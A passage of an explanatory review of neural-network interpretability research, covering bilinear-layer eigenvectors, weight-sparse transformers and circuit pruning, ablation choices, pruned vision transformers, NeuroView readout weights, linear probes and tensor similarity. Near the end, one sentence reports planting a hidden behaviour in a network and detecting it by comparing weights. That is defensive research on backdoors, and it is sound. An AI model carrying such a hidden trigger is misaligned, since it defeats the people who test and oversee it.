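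Eigenvectors also depend on an arbitrary choice, the scale of the inputs. Suppose the layer below doubles h1, and the bilinear layer halves its weight to compensate. The input (2, 3) becomes (4, 3) and the output is still 6, but the two terms are now 6.125 and −0.125 instead of 6.25 and −0.25. Unlike pixels, hidden activations usually have no natural common scale.

Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to one another, but useful patterns may not be. Suppose a score is the sum of two squared stroke detectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), that aren't at right angles. The eigenvectors are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of the detectors' sum and difference, so neither is a stroke detector. Infinitely many pairs of detectors produce the same matrix, so the weights don't determine the original pair.

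An eigenvector can also have several meanings, because an input can match it with either sign. One eigenvector for the digit 1 responds to 1s slanting in either direction. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be more common in language models, where any one input uses only a few of the possible features. A large eigenvalue also isn't enough to establish what a pattern is for. The strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most to pictures of 4s, and a negative eigenvector probably cancels that response, much as the glare unit cancelled glare.

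There is a theoretical argument that training favours separate patterns. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, consider a layer learning a target matrix made of perpendicular patterns. If c is the learned strength of one pattern and s is its target strength, then c changes at the rate

(a² + b²)(s − c),

where a and b measure how strongly the layer's two sets of weights already contain that pattern. No other pattern appears in the formula, so one could be removed without disturbing the rest. But the derivation assumes that the learned matrix has already lined up with the target's patterns, and that training directly reduces the squared distance between the two matrices. A classifier trained on real pictures satisfies neither assumption exactly. Nema and colleagues recommend bilinear layers for tasks with algebraic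 structure, and not as a universal replacement for ReLU.

Results from the bilinear autoencoders suggest that no single set of patterns is the right one. Versions that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activations shared 15% to 50% of their individual features, but the overall structure those features described matched by over 90% when the settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which decomposition is easiest to understand instead of which is true.

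Wong and colleagues asked people to predict a network's answers from the units of a sparse readout, but none of these papers ran a similar test with eigenvectors. The claim that eigenvectors are easy to understand therefore rests on the researchers' own descriptions of them, although the adversarial masks show that the patterns affect the network's answers.

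## Networks with few connections

Units in an ordinary transformer have too many connections for a reader to trace. If a layer reads from 2,048 channels of the residual stream, each of its hidden units has 2,048 incoming weights. If most of those weights were zero, a reader would have only a few connections to trace.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks like this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They hoped this would discourage superposition, because spreading a concept over many units requires connections, and a sparse network has few. Leo Gao adds in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, which are unhelpful connections between features that happen to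 share units.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models are small transformers, mostly with eight layers, that learn to continue Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two of the four weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, they become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The next step updates all four, so a removed connection can return if its new absolute value exceeds that of one of the weights that were kept.

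Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and gradually reduce the number of non-zero weights, usually over the first half of training. They found that this helped substantially. They also try to leave each unit with at least four non-zero weights, because units with fewer tend to stop responding to anything. They keep only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

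The network keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) using only the current token. The table is easy to understand, and with it, the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow one another.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string, because Python adds to them with different commands.

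For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's nodes are individual MLP units, channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. An MLP unit that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

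The search gives every node a mask, a switch that either keeps the node or fixes its activation at its average over the training data. It then adjusts the masks to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. A switch has no useful gradient for training, so the search uses the gradient of a sigmoid instead. The weights do not change. Gao and colleagues usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which a model would reach by giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time.

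The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Fixing the circuits' nodes at their average values, with the rest of the model intact, badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring circuit size mainly by the number of edges, since a network with fewer weights has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer language models trained on children's stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

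### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and uses one MLP layer and one attention head. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and softmax turns the results into shares. The head then sums the tokens' values, weighted by these shares.

In the MLP layer, one unit is positive on an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. The attention head, at least nine layers later, uses the first unit's signal as its key, which determines where it attends, and the second unit's signal as its value, which determines what it copies.

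Suppose the code so far has ten tokens, and an attention head's match between query and key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. Softmax gives the mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

The two MLP units and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could therefore have found the circuit from the weights without starting from the task. A dense network would have thousands of connections to check. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so their labels are exact only for this task.

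### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The model must distinguish a plain list, such as [1, 2], from a list within a list.

One channel in an attention head detects opening brackets. The head gives nearly equal attention to every token so far, so it outputs the average of this detector over those tokens. A head two layers later promotes the double bracket if this average exceeds a cut-off.

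An average is an imperfect way to count brackets, because it also depends on the length of the text. In the invented examples below, the detector outputs 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.08.

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plain list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | one (right) |
| Short nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | two (right) |
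| Long nested list | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | one (wrong) |
| Plain list after a comment with two stray brackets | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error, then produced both in the full model. It closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and a comment with unmatched brackets made it close an unnested list with a double bracket. Making lists longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

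This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit describes what the network does. A circuit's small size shows only that a few nodes can do the task, but this one also predicted mistakes on inputs not used to find it. It was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit, and Gao and colleagues had to remove some nodes by hand and rescale others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have 1,217 more, so finding this circuit without the task would probably be difficult.

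Researchers examined only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of researcher time on each. One circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. When the code first defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses the copied name to find that token and retrieve the type. This circuit uses seven attention channels, with 100 connections between them and the rest of the network.

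### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for this work can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered through its matrices, so the chip must either multiply many zeros or use its slower circuits.

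Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models like these to match the most capable dense ones, and are exploring ways to link a sparse model to an existing dense model.

A less demanding restriction might be to limit how many units are active and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which each MLP layer has 8,192 units but only eight can be active on any token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 units and used them to predict which new texts would activate each one. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in a dense model with the same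 loss and 66.7% for units in a dense model of the same width. They estimate that cutting the number of active units from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind individual predictions. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer MLP units were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 units. These circuits are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because each explains one prediction instead of a whole task and includes only MLP units. A reader would still need to work out how the attention heads move information between words.

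### Describing single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* whether a short description could cover every use of a single weight.

The method sets one weight to zero and finds the places in a large body of text where this changes the model's predictions most. A language model reads those places and writes candidate descriptions as short Python functions, up to 100 for each weight. For example, one function returns "true" if the current word is "import" or "from".

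To test a description, the researchers set the weight to zero again but restore it wherever the function returns "true", and measure how much of the lost performance comes back. They then repeat the test, restoring the weight only where the function returns "false". For the "import or from" weight, the first test recovered all of the lost performance and the second recovered none. A description passes if the first test recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%. It fails automatically if it is true at more than half of all positions.

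A description is unlikely to pass by luck alone. A function that was true at a random 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the loss, and the remaining positions would recover about 60%. But with 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions could still fit quirks of the text used to write them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each description on ten separate samples of new text and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its score was reliably high.

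By this standard, 15.0% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights they sampled from two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. One sparse model came from Gao and colleagues and the other from Drori.

Both versions of the study's abstract give ranges for the sparse models that are above the robust rates, so neither can include the full reliability test. One version reports 17% to 35%, compared with 5% to 9% for the dense models, based on descriptions that passed on new text. The other reports 12% to 31% for the sparse models. Switching to another language model changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models came out ahead with every language model, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

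A description of this kind covers when a weight matters but not what it computes. It can still reveal details that a label for the whole unit misses. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. The method can only find patterns that the allowed descriptions can express. One weight in the quotation circuit matters only inside an open string, and detecting an open string requires information from earlier tokens. The best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but one that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

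### Circuits the full model does not use

In February 2026, Drori published four tests of whether the pruned circuits are faithful. He used sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", where the model must choose the pronoun that matches the name.

He first looked for a circuit that did an absurd task, continuing the sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time. The absurd task was harder than the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about ten nodes, but a method that describes the model's own computation should not have found a circuit for it at all.

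Pruning can create behaviour that the original network didn't have. Suppose a network has two units, both of which are 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one. The network adds the first unit to the score for "when" and subtracts the second, so the two cancel and the name has no effect. Pruning the second unit leaves a network that raises the score for female names and lowers it for male ones.

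Drori also found circuits that worked differently from the full model even on a sensible task. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the name. Pruning removed the head's queries and keys, so in the circuit it attended equally to every token. This still worked because the remaining value channels were nearly zero on every token except names. If the value is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, equal attention over seven tokens reduces it to 0.14 or −0.14 but keeps its sign. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

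Some nodes had different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model, so a reader who labelled them from the circuit would have misdescribed the model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

The last test used sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right rule is to match the pronoun to the first name. A wrong rule, choosing the opposite gender to the second name, gives the same answer when the two people differ in gender, as they did in all the sentences used for pruning. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits did well on those sentences. He then tried sentences in which both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability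 of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Pruning had kept the wrong rule in those circuits, although the full model must have been using something better.

Part of the problem may be the division by the size of the residual stream, which amplifies whatever remains after nodes are removed. A few weak nodes can then have the same effect as many. Fixing the divisor at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also improved their handling of same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

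According to Drori, these tests show that the pruning method is flawed but provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. He set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but he later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes.

The results still weaken an argument that Gao and colleagues make for their own method. They acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages can put a network into a state it would never normally reach, but they expect this to hurt performance far more often than it helps. That is reasonable for nodes removed at random. But the search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that help, so even rare accidental improvements can end up in the circuit. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger because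 the full model made the predicted mistakes.

### What to do with the rest of the network

The usual scores for a circuit compare outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness as

(score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated).

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.65 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 90%. To measure completeness, researchers ablate the circuit instead of the rest of the model, and the result should be close to zero for a good circuit. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than usual, since a circuit can match the model's score through a different computation.

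The result also depends on what replaces the nodes outside the circuit.

| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Zero | May be a value the node never takes |
| The node's average | Hides nodes that vary but cancel each other |
| The constant that gives the lowest loss | Helps the circuit as much as a constant can |
| Its activation on a matched input with a different answer | Misses whatever the two inputs share |
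| Its activation on a random input | Is much harder for a circuit to pass |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, proposed replacing ablated activations with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and found that this produced smaller circuits with lower loss. Drori's tests make it unclear whether such circuits are better explanations. Swapping activations between matched inputs has a different fault. In the task of telling sets from strings, both inputs in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap never disturbs the nodes that carry the name, and a circuit could leave them out and still pass the test.

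Gao and colleagues regard a stricter method called causal scrubbing as the eventual standard. It requires that any irrelevant node can take any value it had during training, and that nodes with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. They say their circuits don't fully meet this standard.

In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting networks into simpler parts suggested another remedy. When everything outside the circuit is removed at once, the search can find a set of nodes to remove whose effects cancel. The researcher suggested removing a random selection of the outside nodes instead, or letting an adversary choose the selection that does the most damage. In the two-unit example, the adversary would put the second unit back, so the name would have no effect on the score and the absurd circuit would fail.

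The adversary needs limits, or it could break a good circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a score at random. Together they usually change it by about 0.3. An adversary that could choose nodes separately for each input would keep only the roughly 500 negative ones and lower the score by about 5. The proposal therefore makes the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs, so a node that lowers the score on one input is just as likely to raise it on the next.

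*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies adversarial ablation to an ordinary dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and trains the pieces so that only a few are needed on any input. The others must be removable in any combination, wholly or in part, including combinations chosen to do the most harm. Its predecessor used random combinations. Drori's post leaves for future work whether sparse models would keep their advantage over dense ones under a stricter search.

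Whether two models appear to share a circuit also depends on how researchers extract and compare the circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The ten most important attention heads in a dense model overlapped heavily with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero. But many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave low overlap, sometimes close to chance.

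Circuits for proofs that combine two rules contained some nodes that were absent from the circuits for either rule alone. Removing those nodes from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on its accuracy on the single-rule proofs, as one would expect if the extra nodes help combine the rules.

### Pruning a trained vision transformer

Deleting most of the weights in an existing dense network would take far less computation than training a sparse one from scratch. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes decisions easier to trace in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs. The main pruning method removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Brief further training then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

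For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether a photograph belonged to the class. Zhang took three precautions, two of which address problems that Drori had found. Zhang trained each circuit to match the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, so a circuit was not rewarded for being right where the model was wrong. Zhang also stopped the network from amplifying the remaining nodes after others were removed, and compared circuits only at sizes where they reproduced their models equally well.

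| Model | Accuracy | Circuit's share of all nodes | Circuit's share of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights removed | 80.4% | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights removed | 61.5% | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits have about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense ones, but only because pruning left fewer weights in the network. At 70% pruning, for example, the circuit contains 24.2% of the remaining weights (7.3% of the original number), while the dense circuit contains 22.8% of the weights in its network. The pruned circuits have slightly more nodes than the dense ones and, relative to their size, share at least as many nodes between classes.

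The increase in nodes is small, and part of it comes from the further training. A dense model given the same further training without pruning needed 0.24 percentage points more nodes than the original, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The increase was also not clear in every check. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes with their activations on other photographs instead of their averages, one of the models with 90% of its weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits. Circuits were not clearly smaller in any of the checks, so these results do not support pruning as a way to get simpler decisions.

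Removing the limit on amplification made the circuits of the dense and 70% models much worse at reproducing their models' decisions, but hardly affected the circuits of the 90% models. Without the limit, the comparison would have been misleading, because pruned circuits could have looked smaller than dense ones.

Zhang also checked that the dense circuits contained what the model needed to recognize each class. Pruning 70% of the weights with no further training cut the model's accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Circuits found with learned masks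 can therefore identify weights that the full network relies on. But a typical circuit has about 11,000 nodes (15% of 74,160), far too many for anyone to read as they could the quotation circuit.

These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose networks had few connections for much of their training. Zhang suggests that such a network can organize its computation around the connections it has, while pruning deletes weights from a computation that developed without that limit. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two studies also differ in the kind of network, the difficulty of the task and the measure of circuit size. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test it.

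Training a model further with a direct penalty on connections may work better than deleting them. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing language models with up to 7 billion parameters, penalizing attention connections while holding the loss at its original level. About 0.4% of those connections were enough to maintain that loss. The method makes attention sparse but not the weights, so it shows more clearly where a model moves information but leaves the units in its MLP layers as densely connected as before.

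## Questions about depth, training and repeatability

When researchers can see how each unit feeds the decision, they can compare how two equally accurate networks reach their answers. The NeuroView papers make many such comparisons, across datasets, camera angles, training pictures and starting weights. But neither paper reports repeated runs, and two networks trained in the same way can differ. A difference between two charts may therefore reflect only that variation, and not anything about the scenes, sounds or time series.

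### Whether the last layer decides

*NeuroView* plots the readout weights of every layer, and their profiles varied across networks and classes. In a VGG-11 (a smaller relative of VGG-16) trained on scenes, the largest weights for "ballroom" were in the deeper layers. A VGG-11 trained on 64 kinds of texture had a different profile for "aluminium foil". In an AlexNet trained on spectrograms (pictures of a sound's frequencies over time), most of the large positive weights were in the last two convolutional layers. The first layer counted against the class for one sound, while the first three layers had no clear negative weights for another. *NeuroView* concludes that the last layer is not the most heavily weighted for textures and sounds.

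These profiles are weak evidence about the datasets. Each chart shows a single class, and the two sounds differed even within one network, so the difference between ballrooms and foil could come from the classes rather than the datasets. It could also come from the architecture, since the sound network was an AlexNet, and an AlexNet trained on scenes also had some of its highest weights outside the last layer. Layer size matters too. The last four convolutional layers of VGG-11 contain 2,048 of its 2,752 channels, so about three-quarters of the largest weights would fall there even if the weights were random.

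The designers also classified solid objects from 12 camera angles. The usual method keeps only the largest value of each feature across the views. They instead gave each view its own VGG-11 and connected all 33,024 units to one readout, which raised accuracy from 90.9% to 91.6%. They averaged the readout weights for each view. Four views had a positive average for one class, and only one view did for another, which they took as evidence that some classes benefit from several views.

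The sign of an average weight can't establish this, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. A better test would be to replace one view's contributions with their averages and measure the drop in accuracy on each class.

Even with centred weights, a layer's readout weights measure only its direct effect on the decision. In a chain such as VGG-11, replacing the first layer's activations with constants would make every later layer constant too, so the first layer's total effect accounts for all the variation in the decision.

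The information in different layers also overlaps. Suppose a readout gets 70% of answers right from an early layer, 90% from a late one and 91% from both. The late layer alone is nearly as accurate as the two together, yet training could give the early layer a large share of the weight. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, handle overlap by choosing layers one at a time. After each choice, their method subtracts from the remaining layers whatever the chosen ones can predict, then tests how well what is left explains the remaining errors. They found that useful information does not rise steadily with depth. Their score also favours layers whose activations spread evenly over many directions, and each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the selected layers are a good set rather than a ranking by importance.

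### What linear probes add

A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can predict the correct label from a layer's output. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate probe on each layer and blocked its training signal from reaching the network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on ImageNet fell from 99% at the input to 77% about halfway through and 31% at the end, with only one very small increase along the way. The later layers present information about the picture in a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't contain more of that information than the earlier layers, because the network computes them from those layers.

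Part of a probe's success may not come from training. On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe result on a trained network needs to be compared with one on an untrained network.

Probes also suggest that a NeuroView profile may not apply to an ordinary network. NeuroView directly trains every layer to be useful to a linear classifier, whereas ordinary training does this only for the last layer, and any such usefulness in earlier layers is a by-product. Shortcuts like NeuroView's can change what the layers learn. When Alain and Bengio added a connection that skipped the first half of a 128-layer network, the network learned its task, but their probes detected no useful signal passing through the skipped half.

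Which layer works best depends partly on what the network was trained to do. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, with average gains of 2% to 16%. In four of five image transformers, however, accuracy rose up to the final layers. The exception was AIM, whose best layers were in the middle. AIM learned to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the kind of data, which is plausible but rests on a single image model trained this way.

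Other tests found less to gain from the middle layers. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), an intermediate layer was usually best, but the last layer did about as well. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) looked at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Most networks did best near the final layer, and switching to a single intermediate layer gave small, inconsistent gains.

How close the new task is to the original one explains some of this variation. Evci and colleagues measured closeness by how much a readout on a trained network's last layer outperforms a network trained from scratch. The closer the task, the less an extra layer helped, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Choosing features from all layers raised accuracy on house numbers from 47.5% to 84.1%, but on pet breeds only from 87.4% to 87.6%.

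An apparent gain from depth can also come from a better readout. *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, separates the two effects by finding the best type of readout for the last layer, then keeping that type while changing layers. Suppose a crude average over the last layer gives 60%, a better readout of the same layer gives 66%, and the same better readout on a middle layer gives 67%. Changing layers then accounts for only one of the seven points gained.

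One could test whether networks use different layers for scenes and textures by training several NeuroView networks of the same design on each dataset, starting from different random weights. For each layer in turn, one would cut its connections to the readout, refit the remaining readout weights and record how much accuracy drops. If these drops differ more between a scene network and a texture network than between two scene networks, the dataset affects which layers the networks use. Repeating the test with a second architecture would show whether the difference comes from the tasks or is specific to VGG-11.

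### What training changes when accuracy stays the same

*NeuroView* compares two AlexNets. One learned from photographs of scenes and reached 89.6% accuracy. The other learned from the photographs and from copies repainted in ten random artistic styles, and reached 89.3%. Earlier research had found that such training makes networks rely less on texture. The second network had more strongly negative weights in its early layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures, and the designers thought this showed how the change happens inside the network.

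However, a strongly negative weight means that a texture counts against the class, so the network still uses texture. A network that had stopped using it would have early-layer weights near zero, at least after centring. The second network was also trained on many more pictures, so the extra data may have mattered more than the styles. A fair comparison would train several networks with stylized copies and several with the same number of copies altered in some other way, such as by cropping. Testing them on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another would then show which cue each network relies on.

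The paper's colour test shows how much two accurate networks can differ. The designers removed one colour channel at a time from the test photographs and measured accuracy on each class.

| Class | VGG-11 version | All colours | No red | No green | No blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | Ordinary | 95% | 0% | 71% | 8% |
| Barn | NeuroView | 94% | 63% | 17% | 77% |
| Aquarium | Ordinary | 88% | 84% | 18% | 71% |
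| Aquarium | NeuroView | 91% | 98% | 85% | 89% |

On normal photographs the two versions perform almost equally well, but without red the ordinary one recognizes no barns. The NeuroView version's rise to 98% on aquariums may come partly from labeling more pictures as aquariums, since everything looks bluer without red. The test didn't require readable weights, and it doesn't show that the NeuroView design caused the difference, because two ordinary VGG-11s might differ just as much.

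For recurrent networks, Barberan and colleagues varied the starting values of the weights that connect one hidden state to the next. On the insect wingbeat recordings, two schemes, called orthogonal and identity, produced readout weights similar to those from the default scheme. Drawing the starting values from a normal distribution produced large weights on different time steps. Barberan and colleagues describe the networks' performance as similar in one place but refer to bad performance in another, so it is unclear whether the normal version found a different good solution or trained poorly. A second draw from the same normal distribution might also have produced a third pattern of readout weights.

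They also stacked two, three or four recurrent layers for the Rock data. All three versions scored 76%, the same as one layer, but their weights over time differed. With about 50 test examples, 76% has a standard error of six percentage points, so equal scores are weak evidence that the networks are equally good. They also tested a version that reads the series in both directions. They write in the text that the two directions emphasise different time steps but describe them in a caption as very similar, which shows that judging charts by eye isn't enough.

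A comparison of three types of recurrent network on the Chlorine Concentration data comes closer to a repeated run. In all three, the weights rose over the last few time steps, but the weights on the middle steps differed. The shared rise is more likely than the middle weights to reflect the data, though it could also arise because the last hidden states draw on the most input.

All these comparisons need repeated runs, because each attributes a difference between networks to the way they were trained. With five networks in each of two conditions, there are 126 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five. If the true division gives the largest gap between average profiles, chance would produce that result less than 1% of the time. With one network in each condition, there is only one possible division, so there is nothing to compare it with. Repeated runs are unnecessary only when the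 aim is to explain one particular network, because its weights are already fixed.

### Whether two runs learn the same thing

Matching weights entry by entry is a poor way to measure how similar two runs are. In the small ski resort network, C and D have readout weights of 2 and −1 for ski resort, and −0.5 and 2.5 for forest. Swapping the two units along with all their connections leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the old and new readout weights is −0.57. A layer of 512 units has 512 × 511 × 510 × … possible orders, and each ReLU unit's incoming weights can also be scaled up and its outgoing weights scaled down by the same factor without changing the answers. Unit 17 in one run therefore has no special relation to unit 17 in another. Totals by layer, time step or concept don't depend on the order of the units, which makes them the most useful NeuroView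 quantities to compare across runs.

The eigenvectors of a bilinear network also avoid this problem, because they are patterns of pixels, and pixels have the same order in every run. Pearce and colleagues trained five digit networks of each size and compared their eigenvectors. The top eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was higher for larger networks. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative.

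This is the best evidence of repeatability for any of the special designs, but it covers small networks on an easy task. Comparing the patterns with random ones is also a lenient test, because all digits occupy the middle of the picture. Comparing the "3" pattern from one run with the "8" pattern from another would show how much of the agreement is specific to the digit. Adding noise to the training pictures also changes the eigenvectors. To show that a pattern reflects handwritten digits and not the training recipe, it would have to reappear with different noise levels and different samples of training pictures.

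Eigenvectors can also exaggerate differences. The matrices

(1.01, 0; 0, 1) and (1, 0.01; 0.01, 1)

are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Their top eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, which have a similarity of only 0.71. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, tiny changes can rotate their eigenvectors a long way, so it is safer to compare whole matrices.

### Tensor similarity

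Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks built from bilinear layers and bilinear attention. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between two networks' complete sets of interaction weights. It can be written in terms of the networks' outputs f and g:

similarity = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[f(x)·f(x)] × E[g(x)·g(x)]).

E is the average over random inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the dot multiplies matching class scores and adds the results. For polynomials, this average follows from the weights, so no inputs are needed. If one bilinear layer has a single score with symmetric interaction matrix A, and another has B, the top of the fraction is

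2 × (sum of matching entries of A and B multiplied together) + (sum of A's diagonal) × (sum of B's diagonal).

The similarity is 1 only if one network's scores are a positive multiple of the other's. Reordering units, moving scale between a unit's weights, swapping a unit's two sets of weights or splitting a unit into several does not affect the similarity, because the network still computes the same polynomial.

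Unrelated networks can have a similarity score above zero, so zero is not always the right baseline. For example, h1² and h2² use different inputs, but the formula gives them a similarity of 1/3 because neither is ever negative. The paper's algorithm for bilinear layers omits the formula's second term and would give them a similarity of zero, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

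Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the similarity measure. Suppose one network has scores f and −f, and another has f + g and −f + g, where g is unrelated to f but equally large. Their probabilities are identical, but their similarity is 0.71. Centring the scores first would fix this.

Deep networks are harder to compare. Treating every rearrangement of a deep polynomial as equivalent would require writing it out in full, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove the redundancy one layer at a time. Suppose one network computes x1x2 and x3x4 in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another starts with x1x3 and x2x4. Both compute x1x2x3x4, but the layer-by-layer method gives them a similarity of zero because their first layers have no product in common. A low score between deep networks can therefore mean that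 they compute the same function in different ways.

The main experiments follow networks through training. One network first learned to recognise the house-number digits 0 to 4, then the other digits one at a time. The researchers later removed the 9s from training and put them back. Tensor similarity distinguished the versions that could recognise 9s from those that could not, and the change was clearest in the part of the weights for class 9. In another test, the researchers trained a network to have a hidden behaviour that ordinary pictures don't trigger. Comparing weights detected this behaviour, but comparing outputs on ordinary pictures barely did.

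A third network learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its accuracy on new sums jumped from chance to perfect, but tensor similarity showed that its weights continued to reorganize long afterwards. In a two-layer language model, tensor similarity distinguished several stages of training, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

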